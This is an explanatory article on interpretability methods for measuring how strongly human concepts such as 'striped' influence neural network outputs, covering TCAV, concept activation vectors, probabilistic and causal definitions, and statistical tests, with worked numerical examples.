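# Calibrated probabilistic measures of concept sensitivity in neural networks

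## What does it mean for a network to be sensitive to a concept?

Concept-sensitivity measures quantify how strongly a human-interpretable concept, such as "striped", pushes a neural network towards one of its outputs, such as "zebra". They are part of interpretability research, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known family, TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. Earlier tools mostly produced heatmaps, which mark the pixels that mattered most in classifying a single picture. A heatmap may highlight a zebra's flank without showing whether the stripes, the colour or the outline made the difference. TCAV gives one number for a concept and a whole class of pictures, and it works on a trained network without retraining.

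### Layers, activations and gradients

An image classifier takes in a photo as a list of numbers and transforms it through a series of layers. The list that a layer produces for one input is that input's activation at that layer. In Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, the main intermediate layers each produce between about 82,000 and 353,000 numbers per photo, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Martin, 2019). We can picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension per number. At the end, the network produces one number per class, called the logit. The higher the zebra logit is relative to the other logits, the higher the probability the network assigns to "zebra".

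The chosen layer divides the network into two parts. The first turns a photo into an activation, and the second turns that activation into logits. The gradient of the zebra logit at an activation lists how fast the logit changes as each entry of the activation increases. Two zebra photos have different activations and usually different gradients, so a small increase in the same entry can raise the zebra logit for one photo and lower it for the other.

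### Encoded is not the same as used

"The network is sensitive to stripes" could mean that the activations encode whether a photo shows stripes, or that the zebra logit depends on that information. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a smoothed version of TCAV, treats these as separate questions with separate tests. One test measures how accurately a simple classifier can tell striped from non-striped photos by their activations, which shows whether the concept is encoded. The other measures how the output responds when the activation changes in the concept's direction, which shows whether the concept is used.

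The difference matters because encoding and use don't always go together. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), Huang and Chang trained a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and keeps a separate activation for each, to count up to ten simple shapes. To measure encoding, they trained linear classifiers to recover the count from a single patch's activation. To measure use, they copied a patch's activation from one picture's run into another's and checked whether the predicted count changed to match the first picture. In the final layers, the classifiers recovered the count from patches containing shapes with more than 90% accuracy, but swapping those patches' activations did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, the classifiers recovered the count poorly from such patches, but swapping their activations did change the prediction.

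Researchers on language models had found the same gap earlier. In the controlled tests of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), classifiers recovered a property with high accuracy from a network whose task did not need it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) erased a property from the activations and measured how the model's word predictions changed. How well a classifier could recover the property was a poor guide to whether the model relied on it.

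Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) give a newer case in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They took a linear classifier that tells true statements from false ones using the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and broke those activations down into some 16,000 features. They then ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the classifier's direction, and again by how strongly the model's True/False answer responded to each. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features from this overlap flipped the answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing a set of equal size that only the classifier relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

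*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) argues that a network must encode a concept to use it, since it cannot act on information that its activations lack, but that encoding a concept does not guarantee its use. Huang and Chang's middle layers are probably not a counterexample, although they look like one. A linear classifier's poor accuracy on one patch shows only that the count is not linearly encoded there. The count may be encoded nonlinearly or spread over several patches. High accuracy is therefore good evidence that a concept is encoded, and low accuracy is weaker evidence that it is not, but neither establishes whether the output depends on the concept.

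### Turning examples into a direction

To test whether a network uses a concept, TCAV needs a direction in activation space that represents the concept, which it gets from examples. An analyst collects pictures of the concept, say fifty striped textures, and pictures without it, usually random ones. The concept need not be one of the network's classes, and the pictures need not come from its training data. For one test, Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine and found that "arms" mattered more for the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. The analyst then runs both sets of pictures through the front part of the network, which turns each set into a cloud of points in activation space. A concept activation vector, or CAV, is a direction from the non-concept cloud towards the concept cloud.

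There is more than one way to choose that direction. Kim and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which fits a flat boundary between the clouds, and took the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The classifier is usually logistic regression or a support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary to leave the widest possible gap on both sides. The classifier's accuracy on examples held back from training serves as the measure of encoding. In Kim and colleagues' networks, this accuracy was high for colours in every layer, while for objects it rose towards the output.

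The alternative is to average each cloud and subtract:

CAV = (mean of the concept activations) − (mean of the non-concept activations)

Martin recommended this difference of means because it changed less when he swapped or removed examples. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) arrived at the same formula in *Navigating Neural Space*, but their reason was that classifiers also pick up signals unrelated to the concept. They called the result a pattern-CAV, now often written PatternCAV.

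FastCAV, from Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, starts from the mean of all examples pooled together and points from there to the concept mean. It looks like a third recipe, but a line of algebra shows that it is PatternCAV on a smaller scale. Write c and r for the means of the concept and the random examples, and n_c and n_r for their numbers. The pooled mean is (n_c·c + n_r·r)/(n_c + n_r), so

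c − pooled mean = n_r/(n_c + n_r) × (c − r)

With equally large sets the factor is one half. Once both vectors have length 1, as is customary, they are identical.

A classifier and a difference of means need not give the same direction. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the directions coincide if both clouds are Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, and if the space has so many dimensions that nearly every example touches the SVM's margin. They call these assumptions strong, but across seven image networks they found average cosine similarities between 0.81 and 0.90, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Their mean-based method was also about 46 times faster on average. Both approaches are in current use. *ConEx* (2026), a method for drawing concept heatmaps, subtracts means, while *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion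 counterfactuals* (November 2026) fits a logistic regression.

### The sensitivity score and the TCAV score

Take one zebra photo x with activation a, and let h(a) be the zebra logit that the back part of the network computes from it. Move the activation a tiny distance ε along the CAV v. The sensitivity score is the rate at which the logit rises:

S(x) = limit, as ε goes to 0, of [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

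Here ∇h(a) is the gradient, and the dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. S is the directional derivative of the logit along the CAV. If S is 2, a step of length 0.1 towards "striped" raises the zebra logit by about 0.2. If S is negative, the step lowers it.

The TCAV score for a class is the fraction of its inputs whose sensitivity score is above zero. When Martin ran 150 zebra photos through Inception v3 and tested them against a "striped" CAV at one of its last layers, 146 had a positive sensitivity, for a TCAV score of about 0.97. A score near 1 is usually taken to mean that the concept has a mostly positive influence, a score near 0 a mostly negative one, and a score around 0.5 no clear influence.

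Software does not always follow the definition exactly. According to the PyTorch Concepts library's manual page for *torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score*, the official TCAV code differentiates the classification loss for the target class, not its logit. This tests whether the probability of "zebra" rises, which can give a different result. Suppose a step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit by 1 and every other logit by 2. The sensitivity of the zebra logit is positive, but "zebra" becomes less probable.

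### An example small enough to do by hand

Suppose the chosen layer outputs two numbers. Three striped pictures have the activations (3, 6), (4, 5) and (5, 4), and three random pictures have (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The means are (4, 5) and (1, 1), and their difference is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the unit-length CAV, (0.6, 0.8). FastCAV would instead subtract the pooled mean, (2.5, 3), from the striped mean to get (1.5, 2), which is half of (3, 4) and so scales to the same CAV.

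An SVM fitted to the same six points gives a different CAV. The striped points all lie on the line where the two coordinates sum to 9, and the random points on the line where they sum to 2. The widest gap between the sets is perpendicular to these lines, so the CAV is (0.71, 0.71). The two directions are only about 8 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.99.

The second column below gives hypothetical gradients of the zebra logit for five zebra photos. For the first photo and the difference of means, the sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0.

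| Zebra photo | Gradient | S, difference of means | S, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 2.12 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | 1.06 |
| 3 | (0.5, −0.25) | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 4 | (4, −3) | 0 | 0.71 |
| 5 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 | −0.35 |
| **TCAV score** | | **3/5 = 0.6** | **4/5 = 0.8** |

Photo 4 accounts for the entire gap between 0.6 and 0.8. Its gradient is the longest of the five, so its zebra logit reacts strongly to changes in the activation, but the gradient is at right angles to the first CAV. Tilting the CAV by 8 degrees is enough to change the photo's response from zero to positive. Real CAVs also tilt slightly with each new draw of examples. An average similarity of 0.81 to 0.90 between two recipes is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, although both recipes gave much the same ranking of concepts when Schmalwasser and colleagues tested patterns such as "polka-dotted" and "striped"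 on the class "ladybug".

The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, not their sizes. In the difference-of-means example in the table, photo 3, with a sensitivity of 0.1, counts as much as photo 1, with 2.0. If the sensitivity of photo 5 changed from −0.2 to −20, the TCAV score would still be 0.6, but the average sensitivity would drop from 0.58 to −3.38. A small step towards "striped" would then, on average, lower the network's output for "zebra". Kim and colleagues noted this limitation and said that one could use a measure that takes magnitude into account.

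A separate problem is that the TCAV score counts zero sensitivity the same as negative sensitivity. Changing photo 4's sensitivity from 0 to −5 would not affect the score, but changing it from 0 to 0.001 would raise the score to 0.8. If all five photos had a sensitivity of exactly zero, the score would be 0, which usually means a consistently negative influence, rather than 0.5, which usually means no influence. Schnoor and colleagues list both points as limitations of the definition.

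Both also occur in real networks. In one late layer of Inception v3, Martin replaced the 150 zebra photos with images of pure noise and got the same TCAV score for "striped", though the underlying sensitivities were very different. Counting only sensitivities above 0.05 excluded nearly all the noise images and kept the zebras. In another test, a CAV for "banded" sorted zebra photos very well by how banded they looked, so the network evidently encoded the concept, but its TCAV score for "zebra" was 0. Martin took this to mean that "banded" hardly matters for the class. That may be right, but the score would also be 0 if a step towards "banded" lowered the zebra output in every photo.

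### What people use it for

Most applications check whether a network relies on the right things. Kim and colleagues tested a model that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. For the mild grade, the score was high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up, which was consistent with the model's tendency to overrate mild cases. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

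Much of the work is still in medicine. The melanoma study tests seven concepts on three kinds of network, with twenty fresh draws of examples per concept. It reports how far the average score lies above the average for random sets, rather than assuming that 0.5 is neutral. *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* uses TCAV to check a model that detects a weakly pumping heart against nine concepts that cardiologists recognise. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) applies CAVs and directional derivatives to models that handle both text and images. It uses them to find shortcuts, which are features that happen to accompany the right answer in the data but aren't a good reason for it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning,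 Clever Hans* (2026) treats the suspected shortcut itself as the concept. None of this is routine clinical use, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods in that field, describes TCAV as still largely a research tool.

### What "calibrated" means

A TCAV score lies between 0 and 1, so it is easy to read it as a probability. A well-known standard for probabilities is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, about 40% of the days given a 40% chance, and so on. Calibrated forecasts are not necessarily useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is calibrated, but the forecasts do not help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

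The 0.6 in the worked example is a proportion, three photos out of five, rather than a forecast in this sense. To ask whether a concept score is calibrated, we need an event that either holds or does not, and a way to find out which. The event might be that a photo's sensitivity would still be positive if the CAV came from unlimited examples, or that painting stripes onto the animal in the photo would raise the zebra output. A score can be calibrated for the first event and badly wrong about the second, because a precisely estimated CAV may still point in a direction that represents something other than stripes.

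## In what ways can a concept's influence be stated as a probability?

The sign of a sensitivity score depends on which photo the analyst looked at and which example pictures went into the CAV. We can vary the photo, the CAV or both, and calculate the fraction of sensitivities that are positive. The three fractions can differ a great deal on the same data. Other definitions of the probability treat the underlying influence as the unknown, or replace the small step along a CAV with an actual change to the picture.

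### Varying the photo, the CAV or both

The ordinary TCAV score is calculated across many photos using a single CAV. A score of 0.8 means that a randomly chosen zebra photo has an 80% chance of having a positive sensitivity along that CAV. The score doesn't measure how stable the CAV is, and a CAV trained on fifty other striped textures might have given a score of 0.3.

We can also keep one photo and vary the CAV. Imagine that the analyst collects fresh striped and random pictures again and again, trains a CAV each time, and checks the sign for the same photo. A value of 0.8 means that the sign is positive in 80% of these repetitions. Schnoor and colleagues model the photo's sensitivity as a normally distributed quantity. Its mean is the underlying sensitivity μ, which is the value that the average CAV would give, and its standard deviation is the sampling noise τ. The chance of a positive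 sign is then

P(S > 0) = Φ(μ/τ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

This chance depends on the number of examples the analyst uses as well as on the network. The sampling noise shrinks with the square root of that number, so four times as many examples halve it. For the same network and concept, a photo with a redraw probability of 0.80 at 50 examples would have one of about 0.95 at 200. Only a neutral concept, with μ = 0, stays at 0.5 for any number of examples.

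If both the photo and the CAV vary, the probability is the chance that a random zebra photo has a positive sensitivity along a randomly drawn CAV. Schnoor and colleagues treat this as the quantity that a TCAV score estimates when the analyst has only one CAV. Multi-TCAV, which averages the TCAV scores of several CAVs, estimates it from more draws but has to divide the examples among them. Ten CAVs from a pool of 500 pictures therefore estimate the probability for CAVs trained on 50 pictures, not 500. A value of 0.8 means that 80% of photo-and-CAV pairs give a positive sign. This could be because 80% of the photos are positive under every CAV and the rest under none, or because every photo has an 80% chance of being positive under a random CAV.

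The table below gives hypothetical sensitivities for four zebra photos along three CAVs, each trained on its own draw of examples.

| Zebra photo | CAV 1 | CAV 2 | CAV 3 | Share of CAVs with a positive sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| **TCAV score** | **4/4 = 1.00** | **1/4 = 0.25** | **2/4 = 0.50** | **All pairs: 7/12 = 0.58** |

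An analyst who trained only CAV 1 would report a TCAV score of 1.00, and one who trained only CAV 2 would report 0.25. For photo C, the estimated chance of a positive sign over redraws is 0.33. Over all twelve pairs it is 0.58, which doesn't show that only photo A is positive every time. Three draws are far too few for a serious estimate, but more draws would not make the three kinds of number agree, because the first averages over photos, the second over draws, and the third over both.

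### The probability that the underlying sensitivity is positive

The numbers above describe how often a positive sign turns up. An analyst with one CAV and one observed sensitivity usually wants to reason the other way, from the observation to the underlying sensitivity. This means treating μ as the unknown, and it requires a prior, which is a statement of how plausible each value of μ was before the data came in. With a flat prior, which favours no value over another, Schnoor and colleagues obtain

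P(μ > 0 | S) = Φ(S/τ)

A posterior sign probability of 0.8 means that μ is positive in 80% of cases with evidence of this strength, if the prior fairly describes how μ varies from case to case.

The formula for the posterior sign probability, Φ(S/τ), looks almost the same as the one for redrawing the CAV, Φ(μ/τ), but it fixes the observed sensitivity and lets the underlying one vary. The redraw formula does the reverse, so nobody can calculate it exactly without already knowing μ. If the sampling noise for photo B in the table is 0.25, its posterior sign probability is Φ(1.6) = 0.95 with CAV 1, Φ(−0.4) = 0.34 with CAV 2 and Φ(0.8) = 0.79 with CAV 3. Its redraw probability is the same in all three cases. An analyst who had all three sets of examples would do better to pool them into a single CAV than to choose among the three answers.

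To score a whole class, Schnoor and colleagues average the photos' posterior sign probabilities. A class score of 0.8 means that we should expect 80% of the photos to have a positive underlying sensitivity, not that there is an 80% probability that the concept helps the class. A class score of 0.5 could mean that every photo has a probability of 0.5, or that the sensitivity is almost certainly positive for half of the photos and almost certainly negative for the other half.

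### The p-value is something else

Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even if both sets are random. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, against different batches of random pictures. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. A common variant replaces the baseline of 0.5 with the scores of random CAVs, which separate one batch of random pictures from another.

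The test produces a p-value, which also lies between 0 and 1. It is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one, assuming that the concept's scores have the same average as the baseline. A p-value of 0.8 means that gaps at least this large would appear in 80% of repetitions if the concept did no better than random pictures. Because the calculation assumes there is no difference, the p-value cannot also be the probability that this assumption is true. A p-value of 0.01 therefore does not mean that the concept has a 99% chance of influencing the class.

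The p-value also depends on the number of runs. Suppose a concept's TCAV scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A t-test against 0.5 gives a p-value of about 0.38 after 20 runs and about 0.00001 after 500, although the concept's influence is equally slight in both. The runs also aren't fully independent. Kim and colleagues vary the random pictures but not the concept pictures, so any peculiarity of the concept pictures affects every run in the same way.

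A large p-value can be just as misleading. Suppose a step towards "striped" strongly raises the zebra logit in half the photos and strongly lowers it in the other half. The TCAV score is then 0.5 and the concept fails the test, even though the network responds to it.

Part of the confusion is that a p-value and a posterior probability can be the same number. With normal noise and a flat prior, the posterior probability that photo B's underlying sensitivity is negative is 1 − Φ(S/τ). The one-sided p-value for the hypothesis that it is zero or negative has the same formula, and with CAV 1 both are about 0.05. This agreement depends on the flat prior. If most of the concepts that analysts try have little or no influence, a prior that reflected this would pull the posterior towards 0.5 without changing the p-value.

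### Changing the concept instead of stepping along a CAV

Some definitions start from a change to what the input shows, such as putting stripes on an animal, which a small step along a concept activation vector (CAV) does not do. These definitions use notation from causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, use street photos to explain the difference between a concept's correlation with a classifier's output and its causal effect on that output. Suppose that cars and bicycles usually appear together, but that a bicycle classifier has learned to ignore cars. Photos with cars will still get higher bicycle outputs on average, because more of them contain bicycles. If someone edited the cars out, the outputs would hardly change. E[f(I) | C = 1] is the average output over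 images that happen to contain the concept, and E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] is the average output when someone puts the concept into every image. The "do" marks an intervention, which sets the concept directly and so removes its correlation with the things that usually appear alongside it.

The causal concept effect, or CaCE, is the difference between two such averages:

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

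If the average zebra output is 0.7 with stripes on every animal and 0.1 with stripes on none, the CaCE is 0.6, meaning that the output is 0.6 higher on average with stripes than without them. The CaCE is a difference between outputs, not a probability. It can be negative, and it has no fixed limits if the output is a logit. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole list of class probabilities as the output, so its effect is a list with one difference per class. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the differences add up to 0.

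The averages in CaCE are over images from a particular generating process, so the same network can have a different CaCE on street photos than on synthetic ones. Goyal and colleagues also assume that one concept can be changed without changing the others, which is false for concepts that exclude each other, such as "day" and "night".

Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, define the effect for a single input, the individual causal concept effect or ICaCE. They work with restaurant reviews, where a concept might be the quality of the food. For a review x that came out of a situation u,

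ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′, U = u)] − f(x)

Here c′ is the new value of the concept, and U stands for everything else behind the review, such as the diner, the evening and the waiter, which all stay the same. The formula averages over the many ways the diner could have worded the altered review. In practice, Abraham and colleagues use one edited review and subtract the network's output for the original from its output for the edit. In one of their toy examples, a four-star review praises the lobster and complains about the waiter. Changing the lobster to terrible lowers the review to two stars. If a network's predicted rating fell by the same amount, the ICaCE would be −2. Averaging many such differences gives an estimate of the CaCE.

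Authors differ on what counts as "the same" after the change. Goyal and colleagues hold every other concept fixed, while Toker and colleagues let the change affect any concept that depends on the altered one. A CAV-based score measures neither quantity, and Goyal and colleagues report a case with a TCAV score of 1.0 and a CaCE of zero.

### How often would the change flip the decision?

Causal effects become probabilities if we look at the network's decision instead of its output. Let Y be 1 if the network classifies a picture as a zebra and 0 if it doesn't. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, a 2024 paper on computing such quantities, gives the standard formulas. In slightly simplified notation they are:

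- Probability of sufficiency: P(Y would be 1 under do(C = 1) | C = 0, Y = 0)
- Probability of necessity: P(Y would be 0 under do(C = 0) | C = 1, Y = 1)
- Probability of necessity and sufficiency: P(Y would be 1 under do(C = 1), and 0 under do(C = 0))

A probability of sufficiency of 0.8 means that, of the unstriped animals the network doesn't classify as zebras, 80% would be classified as zebras if they had stripes. A probability of necessity of 0.8 means that, of the striped animals it does classify as zebras, 80% would no longer be classified as zebras if they had no stripes.

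The probabilities of sufficiency, of necessity, and of both together can differ for the same network. Suppose the network classifies 30 out of 100 animals as zebras only when they have stripes, 20 with or without stripes, and 50 in neither case, and that whether an animal has stripes is unrelated to its group. The unstriped animals that the network rejects come from the groups of 30 and 50, so the probability of sufficiency is 30/80, or about 0.38. The striped animals that it accepts come from the groups of 30 and 20, so the probability of necessity is 30/50, or 0.6. The probability of both together is 30/100, or 0.3. This equals the causal concept effect (CaCE) on the yes-or-no decision, because adding stripes never changes the network's decision from zebra to non-zebra here. If it sometimes did, the CaCE would subtract those changes from the ones in the other direction, and it could be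 zero even when many individual decisions changed.

In most sciences, nobody can observe both outcomes for the same case, because a patient either took the drug or did not. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) cites Judea Pearl's examples in which a causal model fixes only a range for probabilities that depend on both outcomes. Neural networks are easier in one respect, since an analyst can run the network on a picture with and without the concept, but the second version is difficult to produce.

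Both probabilities can be estimated with an image generator. In *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) generated 200 faces, altered them along six attributes, including youth, baldness and heavy makeup, and estimated the probabilities for a classifier of attractiveness. Heavier makeup and a younger look were among the changes most likely to flip a face from unattractive to attractive. For faces already classified as attractive, the absence of baldness and of a moustache mattered most for keeping that classification. Alipour and colleagues treat the attributes as independent, and they acknowledge that their method does not separate the attributes' effects well. An edit that makes a face balder may also make it look older, and the score would then attribute both effects to baldness.

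Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, deal with this by adding an explicit causal model of how the concepts affect one another. One of the classifiers they explained was trained on celebrity photos to identify young faces. Among test faces without grey hair that it classified as young, adding grey hair changed the classification for 31.8% overall, 58.0% of men and 18.1% of women. Adding glasses changed it for 0.2%. They warn that the generated images with grey hair were of poorer quality, which may account for some of the effect.

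The estimate depends on the causal model, in which makeup can change whether a nose looks pointed and whether eyebrows look arched. For young women without makeup whom the second classifier rated unattractive, the probability that makeup would be sufficient to change the rating was 0.410. The estimate was 0.353 when makeup was assumed not to affect the other concepts. Using only the causal graph and the data, without assuming one exact set of causal rules, the probability lies between 0.401 and 0.442. This range accounts for uncertainty about the rules, but not about the graph or the quality of the edits.

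Bjøru and colleagues also calculated TCAV scores for the same classifier. Giving young women arched eyebrows changed the rating from unattractive to attractive for 3.4% of them, while the TCAV score of "arched eyebrows" for women was 0.995. Some of this gap may arise because a small step towards a concept can raise the output in almost every photo but move very few of them over the decision boundary. That does not explain why removing arched eyebrows changed the rating to attractive for 8.5% of the young women who had them, more than adding them did, when the TCAV score for removal was only 0.011. The two methods therefore seem to differ on the direction of the influence as well as its size. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that the CAV picked up other traits that tend to accompany arched eyebrows in the photos. Flaws in the edited images are another possible reason.

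"Necessity" and "sufficiency" also have other definitions. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) defines the probability of sufficiency as the chance of the output given the factor, and the probability of necessity as the chance of the factor given the output. It compares them to precision and recall. If nearly all the zebras in a set of ordinary photos stood on grass, "grass" would have a probability of necessity near 1 for "zebra", even if the grass had no effect on the network's output.

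*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) also intervenes, but on the activations of models that handle text and images, not on the pictures themselves. Its necessity and sufficiency rates are the shares of examples that pass each test. In questions about capital cities, the necessity rate was higher for the components that represent the capital than for those that represent the country. Rates of this kind show whether the answer depends on those components, but not whether the components represent the concept. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) uses "sufficient" for a logical guarantee instead of a probability, and its "concepts" are single neurons that need not mean anything to a person.

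### Does the output depend on the concept, given the others?

It is also possible to leave the pictures as they are and test whether the output and the concept vary together across them. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, measure the amount of a concept in a picture as the inner product of the picture's activation and the concept's vector. The vector can be a CAV. They test three hypotheses, each of which says that the concept does not matter:

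- Across all pictures, the output is independent of the amount of the concept.
- Across all pictures, the output is independent of the amount of the concept once we know the amounts of the other listed concepts.
- For one picture, fixing the concept at its observed amount does not alter the distribution of outputs, when some chosen set of other concepts is already fixed.

Their example for the second hypothesis is a classifier's "dog" output, which may well be related to "stick" because dogs often carry sticks. If the amounts of "tail" and "paws" already account for that relation, "stick" adds no information about the output, and the hypothesis is true for "stick".

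Dependence in this sense differs from sensitivity, even in a simple network. Suppose the activation has two entries that tend to rise and fall together, the output is just the first entry, and the concept's vector points along the second. The sensitivity score is zero, because a step along the second entry leaves the output unchanged. But the output and the amount of the concept still tend to rise and fall together across pictures. Teneggi and Sulam prove more generally that, for a linear classifier, being at right angles to a concept is not the same as being independent of it. Conditioning on the other concepts removes this kind of association only if they include the concept responsible for it.

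#### How the betting works

Teneggi and Sulam test each hypothesis with a betting game. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that the concept doesn't matter.

1. Take a new picture and record the network's output, the amount of the concept and the amounts of the other concepts.
2. Make a fake copy of the record. It keeps the output and the other concepts, but replaces the amount of the tested concept with a random draw from the values it could plausibly take alongside those other concepts.
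3. Score both records with a function that uses earlier rounds only and is meant to give genuine records higher scores than fakes.
4. Turn the difference between the scores into a payoff κ between −1 and 1, positive if the genuine record scored higher.

If the bettor stakes a fraction v of the current wealth K, the wealth after round t is

K_t = K_{t−1} × (1 + v_t κ_t)

If the concept adds no information about the output beyond what the other concepts provide, genuine and fake records are statistically interchangeable, so no betting strategy makes money on average. If the concept does add information, the scoring function can learn to spot the fakes, and the wealth tends to grow. For example, with half the wealth at stake and a payoff of 0.5 in every round, the wealth grows by a quarter each time and passes 20 in round 14.

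Under this test, a concept counts as important as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the false-positive rate the analyst will accept. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. If the concept does not matter, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, because the wealth then behaves like that of a bettor in a fair game. If many such bettors start with 1 and stop on reaching 20, their average wealth stays at 1. Nobody's wealth can fall below zero, so at most one in twenty of them can reach 20.

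The betting score's guarantee holds at every point in the test, so the analyst can check after each picture and stop at any time without losing the guarantee. With an ordinary t-test, an analyst who keeps adding runs until the p-value drops below 0.05 will get false alarms far more than 5% of the time. In Teneggi and Sulam's experiments, the betting test also needed fewer pictures when the dependence was strong, so they rank concepts by how quickly each reaches the threshold. They have no statistical guarantee for the time a concept takes, so the ranking has weaker support than the test.

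#### What the error rate covers

*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) shows that a betting score is a likelihood ratio. A score of 20 means that the results were 20 times as probable under the alternative that the bets imply as under the hypothesis being tested. It doesn't mean that the concept has a 95% probability of mattering. To get a probability, we again need a prior. If only 1% of the candidate concepts matter, and the ones that matter behave as the alternative describes, a score of 20 raises the probability that a candidate matters from 1% to about 17%.

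Testing many concepts at once requires stricter thresholds. Teneggi and Sulam control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the reported concepts. With 20 candidates and α = 0.05, reporting a single concept requires a wealth of at least 400, reporting two requires at least 200 for each, and reporting ten requires at least 40 for each. The expected share of false alarms is then at most 5%, however the tests are related. This comes closer to what a reader of the results wants to know, but it is an upper limit for the whole list, not a probability for any one concept.

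The guarantee requires the fake amounts in step 2 to come from the right distribution, which nobody knows exactly for real data. Teneggi and Sulam approximate it from the data, which they consider feasible for about 20 concepts. If the approximation is poor, the bettor may win by telling the bad fakes from the real amounts, and the test can then flag a concept that does not matter.

The test is also not guaranteed to detect a concept that influences the output. Teneggi and Sulam ran the conditional test on artificial data with a known answer, using two kinds of scoring function. The kind restricted to linear comparisons never detected the concept, however strongly the output depended on it. So when a concept fails to reach the threshold, the reason may be the choice of scoring function rather than the network.

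### Which question does each definition answer?

| Question | Quantity |
|---|---|
| In what share of the class's photos does a small step along this CAV raise the output? | TCAV score |
| For this photo, how often would a CAV from fresh examples give a positive sign? | Probability over CAV redraws |
| How often would a random photo and a fresh CAV give a positive sign? | Probability over photos and CAVs, which Multi-TCAV estimates |
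| Given the CAV we have, how probable is it that this photo's underlying sensitivity is positive? | Posterior sign probability |
| How unusual would these scores be if the concept did no better than the baseline? | p-value |
| How much does the output change, on average or for one input, when the concept changes? | CaCE or ICaCE |
| How often would adding the concept turn a "no" into a "yes"? | Probability of sufficiency |
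| How often would removing the concept turn a "yes" into a "no"? | Probability of necessity |
| Does the output vary with the concept in a way that the other listed concepts do not account for? | Conditional betting test |

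## Why can the usual score stay noisy however many examples are used?

Collecting more example pictures makes the CAV and each photo's sensitivity score more stable, but it doesn't always stabilize the TCAV score, which uses only the sign of each sensitivity. If the underlying sensitivity is zero, the estimated sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, however precisely we estimate the CAV.

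### How quickly a CAV settles down

In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) analysed how a CAV varies between draws of random pictures. They kept the concept pictures fixed and let the number N of random pictures grow. This matches common practice, since Broden, a standard collection of labelled concepts, has about 50 pictures per concept, while ImageNet can supply a million random ones. They measured variability by the CAV's total variance, which is the sum of the variances of its entries over repeated draws.

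For a difference of means, the result takes only a few lines. The concept mean is the same in every draw, so all the variation comes from the mean of the N random activations. The variance of a mean of N independent draws is 1/N times the variance of a single draw, so

total variance of the CAV = (total variance of one random activation) / N

Ten times as many random pictures cut the variance to a tenth, and the typical error to about a third.

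Logistic regression is harder to analyse because there is no explicit formula for the CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the CAV is asymptotically normal. This means that if we take the gap between the CAV and its limit and multiply it by √N, the result approaches a normal distribution whose spread no longer depends on N. The proof needs four assumptions:

- The random pictures surround the concept mean. Whichever way we look from the average concept activation, some minimum share of the random activations lies in that direction.
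- The odds that the classifier gives to "concept" at the concept mean shrink in proportion to 1/N as random pictures flood the training set.
- The CAV converges to some fixed vector.
- Extreme random activations are rare enough for certain averages to be finite.

If a further technical condition rules out rare draws with enormous errors, the total variance then falls as 1/N. The third assumption already assumes that the CAV converges, so the theorem adds how fast it converges and the shape of the remaining error. The equations for the limit also show that the concept pictures affect the limit only through their number and their mean. In this respect, logistic regression is close to a difference of means.

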